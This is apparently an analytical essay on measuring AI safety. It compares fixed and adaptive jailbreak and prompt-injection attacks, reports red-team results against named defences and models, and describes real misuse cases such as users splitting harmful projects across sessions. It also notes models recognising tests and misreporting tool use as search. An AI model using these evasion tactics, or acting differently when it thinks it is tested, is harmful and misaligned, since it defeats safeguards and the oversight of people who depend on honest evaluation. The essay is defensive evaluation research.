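Language models rarely provide hints that clear, but an attacker who gets half an answer, or a weaker refusal, can keep the change that seemed to help and build on it. The chance of success then rises with each attempt. If it starts at one in a million and doubles after each failure, an attacker has about a 73% chance of succeeding within twenty attempts, compared with 0.002% for one who learns nothing. Few attackers learn that steadily, but the example shows why a low starting rate gives limited protection. Biroli's new model explicitly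 excludes attacks that improve step by step, and the other three forecasting methods assume repeated draws from a fixed source.

A conversation gives an attacker more attempts and more feedback. VentureBeat reports a test by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns. An attacker would need about 35 independent attempts, each with a 4.3% chance of success, to reach 78.5%. The test doesn't show how much of the increase was due to feedback.

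*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four ways of using computing power in an attack: random sampling, having a model refine its own prompts, mathematical optimisation, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful prompts. Methods based on rewriting prompts achieved more than optimisation did for the same computing power. Optimisation also uses feedback, so feedback alone doesn't make an attack efficient. With all four methods, success rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

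An attack's chance of success also depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target language models. More capable models were better attackers, but their success dropped sharply when the target was more capable than they were. One plausible reason is that a weaker model can't tell which of its failed attempts came close. A developer who tests a new model with a weaker attacker may therefore get a reassuring result that won't hold once stronger attackers become available.

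Research on image recognition shows most clearly how an attacker can find failures that random testing almost never encounters. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied programs that identify the object in a photograph in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. To a computer, a photograph is a long list of numbers, and adding a little random noise to each number produces a grainy copy. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the program misidentify 1% of the copies, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. How far is the original photograph from that boundary?

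Suppose an image classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, where each copy is made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in the image. Suppose also that a flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers. Only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary can move a copy across it. That part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, which exceeds 0.23 with a probability of 1%, so the boundary must be 0.23 away from the photograph. But the noise also moves the photograph in every other direction, and its total length is typically $0.1\sqrt{n}$ for an image of *n* numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so typical noise has a length of about 39. The nearest failure is therefore roughly 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is, although 99% of those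 copies cause no error.

An attacker who took a random step of length about 0.23 would practically never reach the boundary where the program starts making the error, because almost all of the step would go in directions that don't matter. An attacker who could measure which changes made the program less certain could move almost straight to it. Ford and colleagues tested both approaches on a photograph of a panda. When they added random noise of typical length 31, the program mistook 0.1% of the copies for a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.25, and their guided search found one at 0.19. Real boundaries are not flat, but the flat model predicted the distance well for most of the images they tested.

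Reducing the average error rate gives limited protection against an attacker. If the program misidentified one noisy copy in a million instead of one in 100, its error rate would fall by a factor of 10,000, but the distance to the nearest error would only about double, from 0.23 to 0.48. These distances have no exact equivalent in text, since nobody can change a word by 0.23, so Ford and colleagues' formula can't predict how many rewordings separate a refused prompt from a successful one.

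## How much do fixed tests understate what adaptive attackers achieve?

Researchers who propose a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection often test it on a published list of attacks, nearly all of which fail. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 such defences, adapting their attacks to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the majority had reported attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

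### Twelve defences, attacked again

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside material so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds wording chosen to block known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate programs that look for attacks in what the model reads or writes. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON runs the model again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action, MELON attributes the action to an instruction in the outside material.

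Nasr and colleagues attacked these defences in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks and rewards it when they work. Evolutionary search has a language model revise its most promising earlier attempts. The fourth method was an online competition to break the defences, which had $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

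The gradient attack needs full access to the model, while the others can work with its output probabilities or just its replies. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power. Their search attack could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario and had access to any filter's confidence score. Their reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defence.

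They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar encounters injected instructions. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of a fixed attack template supplied with AgentDojo, then that of the search attack. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a model to which developers can add the other defences.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
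|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 5% / 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 1% / 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 4% / 99% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 4% / 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 4% / 82% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 6% / 94% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 84% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 0% / 64% |

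MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, slightly below the template's 5%, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for the search. The 1% was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, which already resists the template well. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the fixed test gave little reason to trust Spotlighting there.

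In the GPT-5 Mini column, the template never worked, even with no defence, so a developer who added a filter and then measured 0% would have learned nothing about the filter. The search attack's success rate did differ between some of the options, at 75% of scenarios with no defence but only 47% with Spotlighting. With about 80 scenarios per cell, that difference is larger than sampling error would usually produce, though the search results also varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance too, but they did not test this.

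PIGuard was the most resistant defence in the table, but the search still beat it in 71% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% with no defence to 39%. The four defences missing from the table did no better on other benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues got past Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case they tried, and past RPO on up to 98% of requests.

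The attackers had ample resources but rarely needed all of them. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Human attackers did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. These figures compare one run of the search with the combined attempts of a crowd, and most of those attempts failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's attack model broke GPT-5.1 more often than human competitors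 had in the same scenarios, but adds that people may still invent kinds of attack the model would not try.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, mostly on whatever benchmark its developers had used, so their results cannot be used to rank all 12. Most of the defences are research prototypes, so the results are limited evidence about the combined safeguards of a commercial chatbot. The static figures in the table come from a single template, and a wider range of fixed attacks would probably have succeeded more often.

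*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) avoids the single-template problem by taking the most successful of several static attacks on each defence. On a small open model, static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON or MetaSecAlign, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues beat eight defences with adaptive attacks in 2025, each more than half of the time. The gap therefore doesn't depend on one team's methods, though its size varies.

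### Why known attacks make an easy test

A fixed test is usually older than the defence it measures, so developers can train the defence on the same or similar attacks, and they tend to abandon designs that score badly. By the time they publish, the test mostly measures whether the defence recognises attacks the developers already knew about. Real attackers see which attacks the defence blocks and look for others, so the attacks they find tend to be outside both the training examples and the test.

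Suppose a filter blocks all 1,000 attacks on a public list, and nine in ten attacks of kinds that aren't on the list. The attack success rate on the list is 0%, which is correct for those attacks, but an attacker has no reason to use them. Someone who tries one attack of an unlisted kind has a 10% chance of success, and someone who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

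Unfamiliar inputs cause trouble even when no attacker has chosen them. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied how to choose which language model should answer potentially harmful requests. Compared with choosing in hindsight, choosing the model that looked safest on past data raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3 percentage points when new requests came from familiar categories, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when they came from entirely new ones. *PIArena* (2026) likewise found that prompt-injection defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

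An attacker who learns from each reply widens the gap further. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded on more tasks when it could see the target's previous responses than when it made independent attempts. The advantage was greater when it had many queries.

Training on a fixed set of attacks has much the same weakness as testing on one. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when they were trained on new attacks found against their current version. OpenAI took a similar approach with language models, training GPT-Red against a range of models that were learning to resist it, so that both sides kept facing new tactics. It then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

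### Does the gap remain in frontier models?

Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to test how well this training had worked on GPT-5.6. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 Argon in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Both teams studied prompt injection. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, independently tested jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

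| Model | Test | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Wallace and colleagues | 0% | Under 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues | Under 1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Franco | 0.17% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Franco | 0.04% | 5.0% |

The tests define success differently, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Adaptive attacks did better than fixed ones in every row, but these models resist them much better than most of the 2025 defences did. Some of that progress came earlier. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack's success rate in an email test fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

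The fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 and Gemini came from the competition in which 464 people broke all 13 leading models. Its organisers, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, collected 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). The competitors were adaptive attackers, but replaying their attacks against a newer model is a static test. None of them worked on GPT-5.6, and fewer than 1% worked on recent Gemini models. The organisers expected security benchmarks to go out of date quickly and plan to hold further competitions.

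GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, which is impressive given that the test switched off the safeguards around the model. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's own attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues partly checked for this by keeping GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some entire kinds of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these held-out attacks, depending on the set. Some of the apparent failures were probably grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can stop any model from reaching 100%.

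Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon against 16 AI agents that ran at once, shared notes and their best results, and could make a total of 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios. When Argon powered the agents, they succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. The agents only had to make the assistant take an unrelated and usually harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked it to book a tutor. A model might refuse an openly harmful action more often, though Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine several harmless actions into a harmful one.

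The result depended heavily on the attacker. Three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon within 150 queries. When one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could also read Argon's private reasoning, it succeeded in 8% of scenarios. Agents powered by Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 65% of scenarios within 150 queries. That rose to 95% when they could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios.

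Franco's study is the largest of the three, with 7,826 harmful requests. A success counted only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies considered the reply harmful. The fixed test put each request into six ready-made disguises, and the adaptive test ran one search for each request. The table exaggerates the difference between the two tests because its fixed rate is a share of disguised attempts rather than of requests. Even if every successful disguise had worked on a different request, the fixed test would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, so the adaptive search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many for Fable 5. Franco used fairly small open models as attackers, and Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that stronger ones would have done better.

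Feedback isn't always what makes the difference. Franco also had the attacking model reword each request once, in a more persuasive form, without seeing any reply. This worked on only 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 but on 7.6% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1, nearly as many as the 8.75% on which the adaptive search succeeded. A fixed test made up of such rewordings might have revealed most of Fable 5.1's weakness. (The two models faced different attackers, so the newer model may not be as much weaker as the figures suggest.)

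Commercial products add safeguards around the model, and the evidence on how much they help is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues left Google's outer defences on in one small test of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their agents succeeded in six of 80 scenarios with 25 queries each, while an adaptive attack published by Meta succeeded in two. If the two attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time, so the test is better evidence that both success rates were low than that either attack was better. Safeguards helped less in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer screen. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

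A simple check outside the model can work better than the model's own defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all their secrets. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

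### What does a failed attack prove?

After 15,000 failures and no successes, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 0.02%, but this bound applies only to further attacks from the same source. Another attacker might, for example, get the model to express the secret in a form the code does not recognise.

Kurakin and colleagues' results show that the rule of three can badly understate the risk from a stronger attacker. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed to break Argon in any of 100 scenarios, which by this rule would put the success rate below 3%. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of queries. Running the weaker attacker on 10,000 more scenarios would have lowered the 3% limit without showing how often the stronger one could succeed.

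One successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, however many others failed, so a test in which every attack fails doesn't prove the defence secure. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that testers should therefore try as hard as they can to break it.

Failure-free miles do not prove that a car will never crash either, but they support a numerical claim about its crash rate, because the next million miles in the same city will probably resemble the last million. A crash need not refute that claim. Waymo's three serious crashes raised its measured rate slightly but left it far below the rate for human drivers. In contrast, a single jailbreak refutes the claim that nobody can jailbreak a model, and the person who finds it can use it again. Testers can learn more about a car by driving it further, but they may need a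 better attacker to learn more about a defence.

Failed attacks are still worth reporting if the developer says who tried and how hard, because how reassuring a failure is depends on the attackers' skill and effort. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Anthropic did not claim that no such jailbreak exists, and its statement is compatible with Franco's results, since he counted harmful answers of any severity.

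Stronger claims have to be based on the system's design. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their attacks could not have worked against it in most of their scenarios. In these defences, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any outside material, so an injected instruction arrives too late to change the plan. This reasoning also applies to injections that nobody has invented yet, but only for tasks that the assistant can plan in advance. If a user asks it to read an email and do whatever the sender wants, it can't choose its actions until it has read the email.

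## What do records of ordinary use reveal about misuse, and what do they miss?

Real attackers already use developers' products, so the records include their conversations. If a developer draws a random sample from all of a chatbot's traffic and judges every reply correctly, the share of harmful replies is an unbiased estimate of the current failure rate. The sample includes today's misusers and jailbreakers in proportion to their share of the traffic, which no test with invented attacks can match, though the resulting estimate can still hide a lot.

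Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is hostile, and 30% of hostile conversations result in harmful help. Suppose also that one in ten million other conversations goes wrong. The last column of the table shows what happens if hostile use becomes ten times as common and the model stays the same.

| | At first | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile conversations | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures due to attackers, per billion conversations | 3,000 | 30,000 |
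| Other failures, per billion conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Overall failure rate | 3.1 per million | 30.1 per million |
| Chance that a sample of 100,000 shows no failure | 73% | 5% |

Attackers cause 97% of the failures at first, but a developer who reads 100,000 conversations will probably see no failures. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no hostile conversations at all. If the developer sees no failures, the $3/n$ rule supports only an upper limit of 30 failures per million, which is correct for the current mix of users. When that mix changes, the overall failure rate rises almost tenfold without any change to the model.

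A larger sample would help, but to measure a rate of 3.1 per million to within 20%, the developer needs about 96 failures, as in the calculation for road deaths, and therefore about 31 million conversations. Only another model could read that many, and it would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, it would produce about three false alarms for every real failure.

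### What OpenAI's traffic study counts

The largest published measurement of this kind is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, the research behind OpenAI's release test on recent conversations. After the release of GPT-5.4, they had a second model grade one reply in each of about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026. About 16 in every 100,000 replies complied with a request for help with violence or related crimes, and about 11 helped with non-violent crimes. By replaying older conversations, they had forecast 16 and 12.

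So a large sample does pick up direct misuse, and the forecasts for these two categories were very good. But the rate is a share of all replies, so it doesn't show how often the model complies when somebody asks for such help. Two models could have the same rate of 16 per 100,000 replies even if one were much harder to misuse. If 100 in every 100,000 messages to a model sought help with violence, that rate would mean it complied with 16% of those requests. If only 20 did, it would have complied with 80%.

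The sample also leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Anyone could therefore stay out of the sample by changing a setting. The researchers also excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

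Those exclusions probably matter more for misuse than for ordinary errors. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's users may behave differently, but a sample of ChatGPT conversations could easily miss most of the cybercrime committed with the company's models.

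### One success can outweigh thousands of errors

A failure rate gives every failure the same weight. If a made-up fact costs its reader £1 on average, one attack that ends in a £5 million ransom does as much damage as five million made-up facts. Crash statistics partly deal with this by counting serious crashes separately, which works for cars because hardly anyone is trying to make crashes worse. Attackers look for the targets that would benefit them most, which often means more harm to others.

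Suppose one company in a thousand stores data for 200 others. A software error that exposes a randomly chosen company's data affects 1.2 companies on average, but an attacker who looks for the best target affects 201. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real attack of this type. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data from about 200 of its customers.

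One subscriber described in the same report, probably an independent consultant in Mali, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. This subscriber would add only one to a count of misusers, but the system covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the operator's request, the system stopped requiring a warrant to compile a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban did not shut it down.

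Severe failures can also be too rare to find reliably in any sample of practical size. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, but a service with a billion conversations would produce about a hundred. If each were a catastrophe, the developer would need to know about the failure long before it appeared in the statistics.

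### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

Some misuse is common enough to appear in a sample but looks innocent. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, the operation generated about 2.36 million messages and reached at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception, so a reviewer could have read thousands of the messages without flagging any.

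Other misusers split a harmful project into pieces. One Iranian user sought help with fake login pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the project into small web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions. A reviewer who judged each request separately would record a high refusal rate for the malicious requests and few failures among the rest, even though the user got working parts of the project.

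A group in northern Yemen did much the same while developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed it. They test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to get around European trade controls on goods with military uses. Anthropic says each request, such as a price enquiry or supplier search, seemed mundane.

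Random sampling is particularly bad at finding misuse projects spread over many conversations. If a developer reads one conversation in 1,000 and a project takes 20 conversations, the sample has a 2% chance of containing any part of it, and about a 0.02% chance of containing two parts, which a reviewer could begin to connect. Sampling accounts and reading all their conversations would work much better, though it would intrude more on users' privacy.

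An account may not correspond to a single person or project. The Iranian user spread the work over 16 free organisation accounts, and one account used for virus research belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some research platforms reached Claude through services with zero data retention, which don't keep the content of conversations, so there may be no text to sample.

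A user may also spread a project across several developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversation and another's for profile pictures. A platform for virologists took prompts that Claude would refuse and sent them to a more permissive competitor. In that case, Anthropic's records could show a successful refusal even though the user got an answer elsewhere.

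The content of a request can be a poor indicator of its importance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an operation that the company disrupted that year. Its accounts, probably in China, had ChatGPT write political comments and draw cartoons for social media. The requests made the purpose fairly obvious, but most of the posts got little or no attention, and OpenAI put the operation in Category One, its lowest rating for reach.

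In October, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category 5, the first operation at that level it had disrupted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, so a reviewer looking for propaganda would have found mostly internal reports. The operators also ran a fake research centre, and much of its published material was original research by employees who didn't know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operation was far more successful than the Iranian one, and its misuse was less obvious, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

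Sometimes even the full text doesn't show whether a reply was a failure. A customer of the reseller used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposed work aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, and Anthropic's filter did not block the exchange. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. The earlier failure-rate formula treats failure as a property of the input, but here failure depends partly on who is asking and why.

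### What misuse reports count

Misuse reports can deal with some of these problems because investigators follow suspicious accounts over time and look for connections between them. But the reports lack a denominator. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of that year. In later updates, it reported 1.45 million for the second half and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. It did not say how many accounts it had in total, so nobody can turn these numbers into a rate.

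Bans rose more than 16-fold in a year, but misuse may have grown much less. The recent totals include accounts that broke the terms of service or came from countries where Anthropic does not offer its products. One person or company can also create thousands of accounts. Anthropic reports, for example, that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to train its own models on Claude's answers, with nearly 5,000 accounts in one of its two main pools. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to this campaign. Hostile use can therefore be more common than in the invented example, and counting accounts can give a very different impression from counting messages.

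The ban totals also include some mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, about 11% of the 398,000 appeals. That 11% can't be used as the error rate for all 11.4 million bans, because people who know they broke the rules are probably less likely to appeal.

Better detection can raise a count even if behaviour stays the same. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic looked for images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with known images, a method that can't find new ones. It later added a classifier, a program trained to recognise such material. In the first half of 2026, the classifier accounted for 2,018 of the company's 15,079 reports to the American centre that handles them. The 2025 count would have left out any similar new images.

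The same problem affects the study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues scored each account by how dangerous its use of AI was. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 dangerous ones. If the developer catches 10% of each group, a third of the banned accounts will be dangerous. If it then catches 25% of the dangerous attackers and still 10% of the others, that share will rise to 56%, even though the attackers have not changed. Guru and colleagues do have some evidence of a real change, because more of the account holders were working inside networks they had already broken into. But they also found that the most dangerous attackers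 often use ordinary-looking techniques, which makes it hard to know how many the company missed.

Some misuse is discovered only because another company notices it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that combined romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. From the scammers' messages, it estimated that they may have contacted hundreds of people, but it could not determine the total losses. Neither a sample of ChatGPT conversations nor a count of banned accounts would have shown the total losses.

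Misuse reports are evidence that particular kinds of harm have happened, and they give a minimum for how often. Anthropic writes that the cases it reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. An average over them would therefore describe what investigators chose to publish rather than misuse in general.

### Where ordinary rates are the right measure

For most mistakes that affect well-meaning users, the failure rate in ordinary use is what a developer needs. A person who asks for a date or a dosage wants the right answer and has no reason to search for a wording that produces a wrong one. If the chatbot makes something up, nobody learns from the error how to cause another. The total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors, unless the mix of questions changes.

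In the March 2026 sample, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 310. That is roughly 2,250 cases, enough to measure the rate to within about 4% if the grader is right and the cases are independent. The category includes only replies that presented something as true when the model's reasoning indicated that it was not, so the rate of all factual errors would be higher.

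Developers can measure bad advice in the same way. About four replies in 100,000 gave unsafe help involving self-harm, and about five reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. These failures can do severe harm to people who never tried to get past a safeguard, so developers should track them separately from harmless mistakes.

Even in ordinary use, failure rates change over time. Across the failure categories in earlier GPT-5 models, the median variation between weeks with the same model was larger than the median change between models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions. Forecasts of these rates can also be wrong. OpenAI's method predicted 127 fabrications per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the previous model's rate of 268 would have been a more accurate prediction.

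But the largest errors came mainly from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. It was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For ordinary users, then, old conversations were a reasonable guide to new ones over these few months.

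Real conversations have another advantage, because models can often recognise artificial tests. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each conventional test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional tests could overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

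The same approach can work for agents that carry out tasks for well-meaning users, although it is harder because an agent's actions change the files and systems it works with. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the software tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool responses, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the failure rates were close to those in the real sessions.

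A developer still needs records of agents at work to measure these mistakes. Sheahan and Carroll tried to predict failure rates in ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Their predictions were fairly accurate for ordinary chat, but the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about the results of a tool. WildChat contained few of the long tasks in which an agent makes such mistakes.

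## How fast do attacks change, and can patching keep pace?

Once engineers fix a fault in a car's software, it usually stays fixed. If they changed Autoware so that a car pulled away faster after stopping for another that had cut in, other drivers would cut in about as often as before, but fewer would rear-end it. An update may introduce new faults, but most drivers don't look for them. When a developer blocks a jailbreak, its users still want the same help, and some will look for another way to get it.

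The value of a patch depends on how many people who used the blocked attack give up. Suppose three jailbreaks account for 600, 300 and 100 successful attacks a week, and the developer blocks the first. If attackers, like bad weather, didn't respond to the patch, the total would fall from 1,000 to 400. If everyone who relied on the blocked jailbreak switches to one of the others, the total stays at 1,000. If half of them give up and the rest switch, it falls to 700.

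### One search, many users

A person who finds a jailbreak can pass it on to thousands of people who could not have found it themselves. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied a website where people posted jailbreaks during 2023 and voted on whether they worked. They kept 76 that were universal, meaning the same text could be combined with many different harmful requests. Nobody had recorded how often people used each jailbreak, so they estimated this from the votes, assuming that half of all users picked one with many votes and half picked one that was gaining votes quickly. This produced 3,000 simulated attacks, an average of about 40 per jailbreak.

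When misusers share jailbreaks, breaches arrive in clusters. Suppose 10,000 misusers each make one attempt a week, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a working jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, there will be about one breach every two years. Now suppose whoever finds a jailbreak posts it online, and everyone uses it once before the developer blocks it. Discoveries are just as rare, but each one leads to 10,000 breaches, so the average is 100 a week. Even so, there is a 59% chance that a year will pass without a breach. After such a year, the $3/n$ rule would give an upper bound of about 0.06 breaches a week, roughly 1,700 times below the true average. The rule holds only if attempts succeed independently, but here one person's success lets everyone else succeed.

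Criminals may also sell jailbreaks, but there is little public evidence of this. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports discussions of alleged jailbreaks, including some for Anthropic's Fable 5 within a week of its release, but these do not show that anyone bought a jailbreak or that one worked. Public claims can also be unreliable. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

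Automation can replace much of the human work of finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that relies only on whether each attempt was blocked. The attack produced universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest filters in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Both jailbreaks worked on questions about biological misuse that were not used to find them. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's filters, with only one full success.

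The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filters, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. Anyone who received the resulting text could use it without repeating the search. If 1,000 people split the $330, each would pay 33 cents. The UK AI Security Institute has not released the text or the code. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help, so the method will probably spread more slowly than a prompt that anyone can copy.

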